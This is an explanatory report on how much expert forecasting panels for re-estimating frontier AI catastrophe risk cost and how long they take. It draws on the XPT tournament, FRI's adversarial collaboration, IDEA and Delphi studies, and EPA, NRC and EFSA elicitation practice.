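# Cost, turnaround time and scalability of forecasting panels for AI regulation

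## What a risk-forecasting panel does, and where its time and money go

In a forecasting panel, a group of people give numerical probabilities for the same questions, and an organiser combines their answers into one estimate. Panels are useful when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody has been able to measure, and fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies have used expert judgement in this way. Their use in AI regulation is newer. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time) may report a probability that the model will contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. The regulator has no record of past events to check that figure against, and the developer has a commercial interest in reporting a low one. A panel can supply a re-estimate, which is an independent estimate of the same risk.

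The cost and turnaround time of a re-estimate depend on how the panel works. In a hypothetical example, a regulator faces 20 model releases a year and needs a re-estimate for each within 30 days.

### Kinds of panel and kinds of participant

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting specialists to estimate probabilities or quantities and state how uncertain their estimates are. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call it invaluable where data are scarce, but often costly and time-consuming. In a forecasting tournament, panel members compete, and their pay depends partly on how accurate their forecasts are.

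Panels usually include domain experts, who specialise in the subject of the question, such as AI, biosecurity or cybersecurity, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a documented record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. Participants in the 22-expert workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues thought that useful estimates need people who know both the threat and the state of AI, and that such people are very rare. They thought superforecasters might match specialists on some tasks, but left open whether a superforecaster can judge how much a language model helps with one particular step of a cyberattack. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see no empirical basis for giving either kind of expertise more weight in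 forecasts of the arrival of human-level AI. There is no obvious reason why the choice would be easier for forecasts of catastrophe.

Two common procedures are the Delphi process and the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In a Delphi process, participants answer in rounds. After each round they see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own, but they don't otherwise interact. In the IDEA protocol, participants make private estimates, discuss them, and then revise them privately. The organiser combines the revised estimates mathematically.

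### The stages, in order

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) gives unusually exact dates for one application of IDEA. Participants were asked to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including starfish density and water temperature. The subject is far from AI, but a panel on AI risk would go through the same stages.

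The organiser first writes the questions, which must specify a level of harm, a period, and a comparison (the risk with the model released against the risk without it). Without these details, experts can't consistently answer a question like "Will this model cause a catastrophe?" Some risk models also split the estimate into how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows, and each added quantity is another question for the panel. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, pass on advice that about 20 questions a day is reasonable, but warn that nobody seems to have measured how the number of questions affects performance. They also recommend that the organising team include at least one domain expert who helps with the wording and does not answer the questions. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations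 on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, add a dossier of the existing evidence and a trial run with a specialist who will not be a participant. Questions can still be ambiguous after careful preparation. The agencies that collect the reef data reviewed the wording in advance, but the facilitator still had to clarify two of the 14 questions halfway through.

Organizers have to invite many more people than they need, because many don't join or later drop out. Hemming and colleagues emailed 305 people, of whom 101 returned consent forms, 76 gave first estimates and 58 stayed to the end. That is more than five invitations for each person who finished. Those who withdrew mostly said they had too much other work. Participants then sign contracts covering pay, conflicts of interest and, for an unreleased model, confidentiality, since they can hardly judge the developer's figure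 without seeing the test results behind it.

At the briefing, the organiser explains the procedure and may set practice questions. Most protocols recommend this training, though Hanea and colleagues point out that the advice is based more on good practice than on formal studies.

Participants then make their first estimates alone. All three protocols that Hanea and colleagues compare require this, because people who hear a confident colleague first tend to defer. Participants often give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. For the probability of a one-off event, the bounds have no clear meaning, and Hanea and colleagues would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They would still ask for the bounds because they think considering extremes improves the best estimate, an idea that is plausible but poorly tested.

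Discussion brings out misreadings as well as disagreements. One reef participant had entered a starfish density of 60 and corrected it to 0.6 after looking at the data again; the true value was 0.14. In the revision that followed, 44 of the 58 remaining participants changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look rather than from the discussion.

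Aggregating the forecasts takes little time, but the choice of rule can matter more than anything else the analyst does. Suppose four participants put a risk at 0.1% and a fifth puts it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, while the mean is about 2.1%, or about twenty times the median. An organiser who chooses the rule after seeing the forecasts can therefore, in effect, choose the result. Instead of using a simple median or mean, the organiser can give more weight to participants who did well on test questions, or have the group debate until it reaches a consensus.

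Review and publication come last. Someone outside the team should check the calculations and participants' reasons, and the record should be detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened. Soares and colleagues found that many published elicitations in health care lack that detail.

Some of this work can overlap. Recruiting and contracting can go on while the questions are still in draft, and analysts can prepare their code and much of the written record while participants are forecasting. Publication can wait until after the regulator has acted. The stages in the middle must happen in order. The briefing can start only once the questions are finished and the participants have signed. Discussion has to wait for the first estimates, so that those estimates are independent, and revision has to wait for the discussion. First estimates, discussion and revision make up the fielding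 period, the time in which participants are forecasting.

In the reef study, participants had 14 days to make their first estimates. The organisers then took three days to prepare feedback, the discussion lasted 12 days, and revisions took five. The total of 34 days is too long for the example regulator, even before adding time for question writing, recruitment and review.

Participants work for very little of the time a panel runs. In *Recommendations for the Inclusion of Autistic Children in Community-Based Physical Activity Programmes*, a Delphi study from health research, each round took roughly 30 minutes of a participant's time, yet the study ran for three months. Participants had a week to return each questionnaire, and the researchers then spent up to two weeks turning the answers into the next one. Hemming and colleagues thought that, with funding, they could have shortened their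 five-week process by holding a two-day workshop or a teleconference. Soares and colleagues suggest that decision-makers who are short of time consider a protocol that takes a mathematical average of individual estimates, since repeated rounds may be impractical for them. That protocol leaves out the discussion, in which participants could catch a mistaken answer such as the 60 that one person typed.

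### Adding up the cost and the days

A simple account of the money has three terms:

Total cost = fixed cost + (participants × hours each × hourly rate) + accuracy prizes

The fixed cost covers staff, question writing, the software platform and analysis. Participant hours are the number of participants multiplied by the hours each one spends. This account is slightly simplified, because facilitation and payment administration also grow with the roster (the people called on for one estimate), but it is close enough for planning.

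Turnaround time is the calendar time from commissioning a panel to having a figure the regulator can use. Stages that run side by side do not add up, so the formula counts only the slowest chain of stages that must follow one another:

Turnaround time = sum of the stage durations on the longest path

A hypothetical panel of 40 people, each working 10 hours at $100 an hour, would cost $40,000 in participant pay. Fixed costs of $80,000 and a prize fund of $10,000 would bring the total to $130,000. Halving the panel to 20 people would cut pay to $20,000 and the total to $110,000, a saving of 15%. It would shorten the schedule by an even smaller percentage.

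| Stage | Days with 40 participants | Days with 20 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing questions (alongside recruiting and contracting) | 10 | 10 |
| Recruiting | 10 | 7 |
| Contracting | 7 | 7 |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 |
| First estimates | 7 | 7 |
| Discussion | 7 | 7 |
| Revision | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation | 2 | 2 |
| Review | 5 | 5 |
| Turnaround time (longest path) | 42 | 39 |

A panel of 20 is a little faster to recruit than a panel of 40, but no other step is shorter, because participants need the same week to think. Question writing takes ten days but doesn't add to either panel's turnaround, because it happens during recruiting and contracting, which take longer. If the regulator already had participants under contract, it would avoid the 17 days of recruiting and contracting, but the briefing would have to wait for the questions, so turnaround would fall only from 42 days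 to 35.

How much a smaller roster saves depends on pay's share of the total cost. With 200 participants on the same terms, pay would be $200,000 out of $290,000, and halving the roster would save 34%. So the first question to ask about a quoted price is how much of it is fixed.

### Judging whether the figure is any good

A standard measure of accuracy for ordinary forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not, the squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.065. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

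This measure doesn't work well for catastrophe forecasts. Suppose one panel puts the risk from each release at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no catastrophe follows. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both close to perfect, and a forecaster who had said zero would beat them both. Waiting for more releases doesn't help much. If the true risk were 1% per release, the example regulator would still have an 82% chance of getting through a year of 20 releases without a catastrophe; at 0.1%, the chance would be 98%. A year without a catastrophe therefore favours the lower figure by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. The regulator has 30 days, but to reach odds of 20 to 1 it would need about 330 releases without a catastrophe, which would take more than 16 years, even assuming that the risk stayed constant and releases were independent.

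Flood-risk modellers can compare their predictions with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues write that AI catastrophes have not occurred, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for outcomes would defeat the purpose of the estimate. Even mundane questions can take months to resolve. The reef participants finished on 4 April 2016. The first answer came in May and the last in October, and one question was never resolved because the method of counting stranded turtles had changed.

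The remaining evidence is indirect. One kind comes from short-run questions that can be scored soon, such as whether a model will pass a given test by a given month. Hanea and colleagues recommend past performance on similar tasks as the only sound basis for giving some participants more weight than others, and they want the test questions to have the same format as the real ones and require the same kind of thinking. Those conditions are hard to meet for questions about catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues stress that good calibration on short-run, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long-run, vague ones. A record of distinguishing 60% from 70% is also weak evidence that a forecaster can distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

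A regulator also has somewhat more reason to rely on forecasts if superforecasters and domain experts work separately and arrive at similar figures, though both groups may have read the same reports and made the same mistake. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence because, as Soares and colleagues warn, procedures that aim at consensus can artificially narrow the spread of opinion. Whoever commissions a panel should therefore ask to see the first, private estimates as well as the final ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 panel on threats to humanity, superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of deliberation. When schools of thought differ that much, some specialists in elicitation would give the decision-maker each group's figure separately rather than an average.

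## What past AI risk panels have cost

Budgets for AI risk panels are hard to find. XPT is the best documented case: its grant size, participant terms, dropout rates and most of its dates are public. It was much bigger than a single re-estimate would need to be. It covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI, involved 169 forecasters, and took about two years from funding application to published report. A regulator can still use it to estimate the cost of a smaller panel, as long as the regulator knows what the published total covers.

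### XPT from proposal to report

In the summer of 2021, three researchers applied for money to run a tournament on threats to humanity. They were Philip Tetlock, whose earlier studies had identified the superforecasters, Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Pavel Atanasov, a decision psychologist. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), a report on grants by the charitable Long-Term Future Fund, put the cost at $572,000. The fund paid $200,000 and another donor covered the remaining $372,000. Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, mainly hoped for estimates that outsiders would find more credible than the best available, which she guessed were those of one philosopher, Toby Ord. A regulator that commissions a re-estimate is buying much the same thing. The team that ran the tournament later became the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI).

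The proposal described a fairly compact exercise in which specialists would choose 10 long-run questions about existential risk and 20 short-run questions that might give early warning of the long-run outcomes. Both specialists and superforecasters would forecast all 30. Mixed teams would then write explanations of the superforecasters' median forecasts, and each team's pay would rise with how much its explanations swayed the specialists on the other team. A representative national sample would also make forecasts. Everyone in it would see the superforecasters' numbers, but only half would see the explanations, so that the organisers could measure the explanations' effect.

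The tournament that opened in June 2022 had about twice as many questions as planned. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by a superforecaster who took part, counts 59. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives 172, presumably because it counts each date and sub-question separately. The $572,000 was the price of the plan before the organisers enlarged it.

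Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the team probably spent six months defining terms for the questions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from public annoyance to human extinction. Participants got about three pages on what counted as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. During the same period, the three grantees wrote a methods paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), dated 18 March 2022. They argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

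Even six months of drafting left gaps in the wording of questions. One question asked about human extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. A superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance at 0.01% by 2100. Somebody then asked whether an alien invasion would count, and the organisers eventually confirmed that it would. The superforecaster raised the forecast to 2%, which is 200 times higher.

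Forecasting had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed and revised their forecasts in separate teams, with experts from all the subject areas mixed together. In the third stage, the organisers merged the superforecaster and expert teams. In the fourth, each team read what other teams had written and revised again. Everyone had to answer the questions on extinction and catastrophe, for several dates up to 2100, and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. At each stage they gave a number and a written reason.

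The organisers had no practical way to reward participants in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100. For questions that would resolve by 2030, they held part of the grant in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For the long-run questions, they asked each participant for an unrewarded personal forecast, then offered a reward for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment that had tested this idea on 1,500 members of the public, split into three groups of 500. On short-run questions, the group paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as the group paid for accuracy, and the group with no incentive did worst. A commissioner using this method can pay prizes as soon as the last forecast is in, instead of holding money back for years. However, participants earn more by guessing the consensus than by acting on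 evidence they find hard to put into words, and at least one XPT participant thought the method encouraged groupthink.

Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. FRI published its report 252 days later, on 10 July 2023. A journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), followed. Participants were forecasting for only four or five of the roughly 24 months between application and report. A regulator in a hurry could have taken the medians in early November 2022 without waiting for the report, but that was already about 16 months after the application.

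### Terms, dropout and fatigue

In their call for participants, the tournament's organisers asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, or a minimum of 36 to 48 hours. They offered each person between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. For someone who worked exactly the minimum hours, the pay works out to about $42 to $56 an hour at the bottom of that range and about $208 to $278 at the top. The organisers also promised $2,000 each to ten people who filled in the form expressing interest, a commitment of $20,000 before any forecasts were made.

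About 500 people applied. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team had written to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked its own contacts to pass the invitation on. Research assistants then had to determine each applicant's area of expertise. Two analysts did this independently, using publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI risk. Next time he would prefer to sample from a list of roughly 2,000 people chosen by a stated rule. That would make it much clearer whom the experts represent, but recruitment would presumably cost more.

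Keeping the experts was harder than finding them. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The reader suggests that superforecasters already think of themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, while signing up for one is odd for an expert with a full-time job. If so, the experts who stayed may have been unusual in other ways too, including in how readily they accept arguments about catastrophe, but nobody tested this.

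Several participants described the experience in the same discussion. One called the tournament a drag at times and continued partly for the money. Another did less than planned because everything took longer than expected. This participant spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for one pandemic question. Teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then the participant had forgotten the details and had only their own notes to rely on. The team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant thought three to five people would have worked better. A third had wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated questions.

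The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions. If each first forecast also took 90 minutes, those questions would take 22.5 hours before any discussion, or about half to two-thirds of the advertised minimum. Trying all 59 questions would take almost 90 hours. One slow forecast on an unfamiliar subject is weak evidence, but it suggests that conscientious participants either went well over the minimum or hurried.

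The long discussion phase seems to have been the least productive part of the project. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a superforecaster's account, reports that persuasion lasted nearly three months but had mostly reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. According to the same account, teams wrote summaries of their reasoning towards the end and read those of other teams, which added very little. Karger and colleagues also found that neither experts nor superforecasters materially moved the other side, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

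Some forecasts did change a lot during the tournament. Domain experts cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run in 2030 from $10 billion to $180 million, though so few of them answered the computing questions that two or three people changing their minds could explain the drop. Spending since then suggests the cut was also in the wrong direction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, because early and late forecasts differed so little overall, a later FRI study of nuclear risk would send about 100 experts a survey, and perhaps a second one later, instead of bringing them together online for four months.

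That seems right for a panel whose members have already thought hard about the subject, but less clearly so for a re-estimate of a new model, where participants will be reading unfamiliar test results and may find the question itself confusing. A week or two of discussion would probably catch most slips like the mistaken starfish density in the Great Barrier Reef study, and nothing in XPT suggests that the third month was worth paying for.

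### What $572,000 comes to per person and per hour

Dividing the grant by 169 participants gives about $3,400 each, but how to interpret that average depends on who the participants were. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while another FRI summary reverses the two numbers. Morris must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question on extinction caused by AI, more than the other summary's total of 80.

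A harder problem is whether 169 people started the tournament or finished it. The dropout rates make a large difference here.

| If the 169 are... | Starters | Finishers | Funding per starter | Funding per finisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone who started | 169 | about 111 | $3,400 | $5,200 |
| only those who finished | about 273 | 169 | $2,100 | $3,400 |

The first row is a little more likely. Every participant had to answer the question on AI extinction, but only 159 of the 169 did: 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 experts in other subjects. Nine of the ten missing people were experts. We would expect this gap if some people, mostly experts, left early, but not if all 169 had completed every stage. A regulator might therefore plan on $5,200 per person who stays to the end.

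At the advertised minimum of 36 to 48 hours each, 169 people would have worked 6,084 to 8,112 hours, and the grant comes to about $94 an hour at the low end of that range and $70 at the high end. The hours actually worked may have been different. If 58 people dropped out and did, on average, half of what the organisers had asked, the total falls to about 5,000 to 6,700 hours and the cost rises to between $85 and $113 an hour. If the people who stayed worked well beyond the minimum, the hourly cost falls again.

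Average pay must have been close to the bottom of the advertised range, unless money came from outside the grant. If all 169 people had received the minimum of $2,000, pay would have totaled $338,000, or 59% of the grant, leaving $234,000 for staff, software, the public survey and prizes. If they had all received $10,000, the total would have been $1.69 million, about three times the grant. Dropouts may have received less than the minimum, which would have left more for other expenses.

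Some money probably came from elsewhere, because the $572,000 grant is a budget and not an audited cost. Tetlock had a university post and Karger worked at the Federal Reserve, so the grant need not have covered their full salaries. The Long-Term Future Fund also asked an adviser to check in with the team regularly and introduce them to people who study existential risk, help that another organiser might have to pay for. The long analysis phase is the biggest uncertainty. Schukraft (2023) states in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave nothing specifically for XPT. In December 2022, however, about five weeks after forecasting closed, it recommended two grants to FRI worth $6.3 million over three years. Those grants were for future research, but FRI kept analysing the tournament for another seven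 months, so some of the money quite possibly paid for people who were writing up XPT. Open Philanthropy also awarded the finished report a $75,000 prize, but this did not finance the work.

If the grant left out two years of staff time at a hypothetical $150,000 a year, the true cost would be $872,000, or about $5,200 per participant even if all 169 are counted. An omission of that size would be easy to make. A regulator comparing bids should ask whether each price includes the organisers' salaries, since academic bidders may leave out this expense, which commercial bidders have to cover in their price.

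Multiplying XPT's hourly cost of $70 to $94 by the hours a smaller panel needs would underestimate that panel's cost. The hypothetical panel described earlier, with 40 people working 10 hours each, cost $130,000 for 400 participant hours, or $325 an hour. At XPT's highest rate of $94, those hours would come to $37,600, less than the participants' pay alone. XPT's hourly cost was low because it spread its fixed costs over thousands of hours. A short panel also has to write questions and set up software, but has far fewer hours over which to spread the expense.

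### Other elicitations on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project on AI was much smaller. Critics of XPT had objected that people who had to think about four kinds of catastrophe could not have engaged deeply with any of them. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for short-run questions whose answers would change their minds.

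Here the organisers did report hours, with a median of 80 for sceptics and 31 for worried participants, and a range of 25 to 100 across individuals. Treating those medians as averages gives a total of about 1,220 participant hours, or about 55 each, compared with the 36 to 48 that XPT's organisers advertised. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary lists Open Philanthropy as the funder but does not include the amount, so we cannot calculate a unit price to compare with XPT's.

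Those hours of debate gave the funder a better account of the disagreement but produced almost no agreement. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said these changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. The organisers hoped to find an event before 2030 that would bring the two sides together, but one of the best candidates would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. A regulator that wants a single estimate should not expect another 50 hours of paid debate to produce one.

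The table compares the two FRI projects with two others for which less information is available. One is FRI's work on conditional trees, in which AI experts helped build a branching set of questions, each conditional on the answers to earlier ones, to find out which events would be most informative about AI risk. The other is a Delphi study of 272 experts. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Project | Participants | Hours each | Pay each | Funding | Fielding period | From last forecast to publication |
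|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT (2022) | 169 | 36 to 48 (advertised minimum) | $2,000 to $10,000 (advertised) | $572,000 | June to October 2022 | 8 months |
| Adversarial collaboration (2023) | 22 | 80 (sceptics' median), 31 (worried group's median) | — | — | 8 weeks | under 16 months |
| Conditional trees | 24 (21 experts, 3 superforecasters) | — | — | — | — | — |
| Delphi study (2025) | 272 | — | — | — | September 2025 | 9 months |

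Only XPT has a price in the table, and one very large tournament can't show how cost changes with panel size. If the example regulator paid for a tournament the size of XPT for each of its 20 releases, it would spend $11.4 million a year, plus an unknown amount of staff time. That is not much compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, but it is a lot for a small public agency. The regulator would also have to find enough people with time to take part.

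AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people from a defined list of those who have published in computer science, asking them questions about AI. As Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris, its researchers can therefore say which population the answers came from, which XPT's organisers could not do. But a survey of this kind shows what a profession already believes. It doesn't help with a re-estimate, which requires participants to study one model's test results, some of them confidential.

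### What drives the cost

Much of a panel's cost depends on how long people spend on each question. XPT participants who worked for 48 hours and answered only their 15 assigned questions had a little over three hours for each, including discussion. Those who answered all 59 in the same time had about 49 minutes for each. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on one main question, the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and the short-run questions that fed into it.

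Karger now thinks XPT should have asked fewer questions. He told Rodriguez and Harris that concentrating people on one topic, or on a smaller general set, would have led to better discussion. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, written by a superforecaster who took part, likewise argues that XPT should have dropped most of its 59 questions to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. A regulator may therefore need only a handful of questions for a re-estimate. Five questions at three hours each, for 40 people, come to 600 participant hours, less than a tenth of what XPT's organisers advertised for. The fixed work of defining questions, which took XPT six months for dozens of questions, would not shrink nearly as much, because a badly defined question is just as damaging on a short list.

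Specialists are the scarcest input to a panel, and its total size can hide how few it has. XPT's 80 experts were divided among several subjects, and Karger put the number of nuclear specialists at about ten. Only 27 AI experts answered the compulsory question on AI extinction. Only two answered an optional question about the largest amount of computing used in an AI experiment, along with 33 superforecasters and five experts in other fields. That question is close to what an AI regulator would want to ask. So a commissioner should look at how many relevant specialists answered each question, and give little weight to the total.

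Higher pay might attract more experts. The participant who wrote the account noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought there was too little money or prestige to attract the very best people. At the advertised minimum, pay was about $50 an hour, which probably meant little to a researcher at a leading AI company. But the adversarial collaboration suggests that pay is not the only factor. Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community recommended its worried experts, who all had a strong interest in the subject, yet the experts' median hours were less than half those of the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics were also more likely to finish tasks on time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. With only 11 people on each side, these differences could reflect individual personalities, but they fit the dropout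 rates in XPT.

The example regulator would run into this limit quickly. If it used the same 22 people for all 20 releases and asked for the same effort each time, each specialist would owe it 620 hours a year, or more than 15 full working weeks. Each sceptic would owe 1,600 hours, close to a full-time job. Few experts with another job could agree to even 620 hours. The regulator would have to find new specialists for each release, cut the hours, or hire people as staff.

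Analysis accounts for much of the remaining time and an unknown share of the money. XPT participants wrote more than five million words of reasoning and discussion, about 30,000 each. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to read it all once. FRI had research assistants and analysts read the discussions and summarise the main arguments, and the report ran to about 800 pages with 2,000 footnotes. FRI could have calculated a median without any of this work. But reading the text can't be the only cause of delay, because the Delphi study had a simpler design and still took nine months to go from survey to publication.

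A regulator could save most of that work by limiting what participants write. If 40 people each gave their reasons in 200 words, someone could read all 8,000 words in about half an hour. Cutting the reasons altogether would be a mistake. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that decision-makers find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from a group recruited online. He added that US intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts partly because officials wanted to see the reasoning behind them. A developer will also want to see the reasoning when a panel rates its model as riskier than the developer did.

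## What nuclear, environmental and food regulators spend on expert judgment

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used expert elicitation since the late 1970s, mostly in regulating air pollution. According to EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), its past projects cost between $200,000 and $2 million each, and a rigorous one can take several years. Large studies of earthquake risk at nuclear sites have typically taken three or four years. The hypothetical 40-person panel described earlier would be cheap and very fast by comparison, at $130,000 and 42 days. A developer who disliked the panel's estimate could point to this difference, so an AI regulator needs to know what the older agencies get for the extra money and time.

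### Four levels of earthquake study

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States reached very different results for the same plants. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009), a US Geological Survey report, attributes the difference to how each study questioned its experts and combined their answers. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) then spent four years working out a common procedure, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1997. The current instructions are in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

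A SSHAC study estimates the yearly chance that earthquake shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. The team collects data and rival scientific models, discards the models it can't defend, and weights the rest. Hanks and colleagues insist that this is not expert elicitation, because the experts are supposed to learn from each other and build something new, whereas an elicitation collects probabilities they already hold. This accounts for some of the expense, since a SSHAC team has to build and test a technical model, while a forecaster on a short panel might work for ten hours.

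The procedure has four levels:

| Level | Who does the analysis | Contact with outside experts | Peer reviewers | Cost and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 people | Little or none | About 2 | Lowest and shortest |
| 2 | A small team, sometimes more than one | Individual calls, meetings or emails | 2 or more | Cost somewhat above Level 1, duration slightly longer |
| 3 | Teams of 5 or more | Workshops | 4 to 7 | Both significantly above Level 2 |
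| 4 | On each topic, 5 to 10 experts or 4 to 6 small teams, who build separate models | Workshops | 4 to 7 | Cost somewhat above Level 3, duration similar or longer |

Even at Level 1, NRC insists that reviewers follow the study from its plan onwards, because a reviewer who finds a serious omission at the end may force the team to repeat almost everything. At Level 2, the team also runs a trial calculation to see which assumptions matter most, and asks the outside experts to confirm in writing what they said. NRC suggests paying those experts because paid experts are more likely to stay until the process is finished.

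The big increase comes at Level 3, which has three workshops. The first covers the main issues and the data, the second lets scientists defend competing models, and in the third the reviewers question the team's draft. NRC also suggests at least four formal working meetings. With two teams of five (one for where earthquakes start, one for how the shaking travels) and four reviewers, at least 14 specialists have to find dates in common. Hanks and colleagues counted several dozen Americans well versed in ground motion, but only five or six acknowledged leaders, who had taken part in one major study after another for 20 years or more. EPA warns of the same shortage, because an expert who gives estimates can't later peer review the result. XPT's shortage of AI experts suggests that AI regulators would have this problem too.

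At Level 4, several experts or small teams build their own models, and a facilitator combines them, usually with equal weights. This gives somewhat more confidence that the result covers the range of expert opinion. But the NRC treats Levels 3 and 4 as equally good for regulatory purposes, so most sponsors of nuclear studies now choose Level 3.

It is less clear that the more expensive levels are more accurate. NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the full range of defensible views. Hanks and colleagues thought the only way to check would be to repeat a study with different experts, which nobody had done. Level 3 does give a sponsor a well-documented argument that independent reviewers have watched from the start, which is useful in a dispute with a developer even if the estimate is no better.

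### How long the work takes and what it costs

The first Level 3 study, which the US electricity industry's research institute finished in 2004, took four years, even though it covered only ground motion and not earthquake sources. A second, on earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, started in September 2008 and was scheduled to take two years. Hanks and colleagues also describe four Level 4 studies. One took three years and the others took four, including a year of waiting for drilling in one case. Much of that time was idle. Participants worked in short bursts, and newcomers forgot much of what they had learned in the long gaps between them.

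Dollar figures for completed Level 3 studies are harder to find in primary documents than durations. NRC's comparison of the levels describes cost in phrases such as "significantly greater". Figures may be scarce because plant owners often pay for the studies. After the Fukushima disaster, NRC asked the owners of all operating US reactors to reassess their earthquake hazard, and they either relied on existing regional Level 3 studies or commissioned new ones. An AI regulator could likewise charge developers for a panel, but it would need to choose the panel itself to keep the re-estimate independent.

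EPA's white paper is more useful for budgeting, though it is not official agency policy. Besides EPA's own range, it cites outside estimates of $100,000 to $1 million for elicitations that use individual face-to-face interviews. US consumer prices have risen by more than 40% since 2011, so all these figures would be considerably higher today. The white paper also estimates how long each preparatory step takes:

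| Preparatory step | Months |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 2 |
| Breaking it into parts | 2 to 6 |
| Identifying the expertise needed | 2 |
| Planning and awarding a contract | 3 to 5 |
| Finding and recruiting experts | 1 to 3 |
| Choosing among them and checking conflicts of interest | 1 to 2 |

Done one after another, these steps take 11 to 20 months, all before any expert answers a question. The agency could shorten this to 7 to 13 months by identifying the expertise and awarding the contract while it was still breaking up the problem. Some of this delay comes from public contracting rather than from expert judgement itself. An AI regulator with a contractor already in place could skip three to five months of work, though it would save less time overall if other steps were running at the same time.

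### The cost of weighting experts by performance

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises on risks in food and animal feed. EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers the Delphi process, the Sheffield method and Roger Cooke's classical model. In the Sheffield method, a facilitator helps a group agree on a single probability distribution. In Cooke's model, experts answer both the real questions and test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. An expert's answers get more weight if the ranges they give on the test questions are narrow and contain the true answers about as often as they should.

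Reliable figures in money or person-months are hard to find, both for EFSA's elicitations and for Cooke's method in general. Anyone commissioning such a study should ask bidders how many hours they logged on a finished one. The extra time participants spend on test questions is easy to estimate. If the 40 people on the hypothetical panel each spent 15 minutes on each of ten test questions, they would work another 100 hours in total. At $100 an hour, this would add $10,000, or about 8%, to the panel's total cost.

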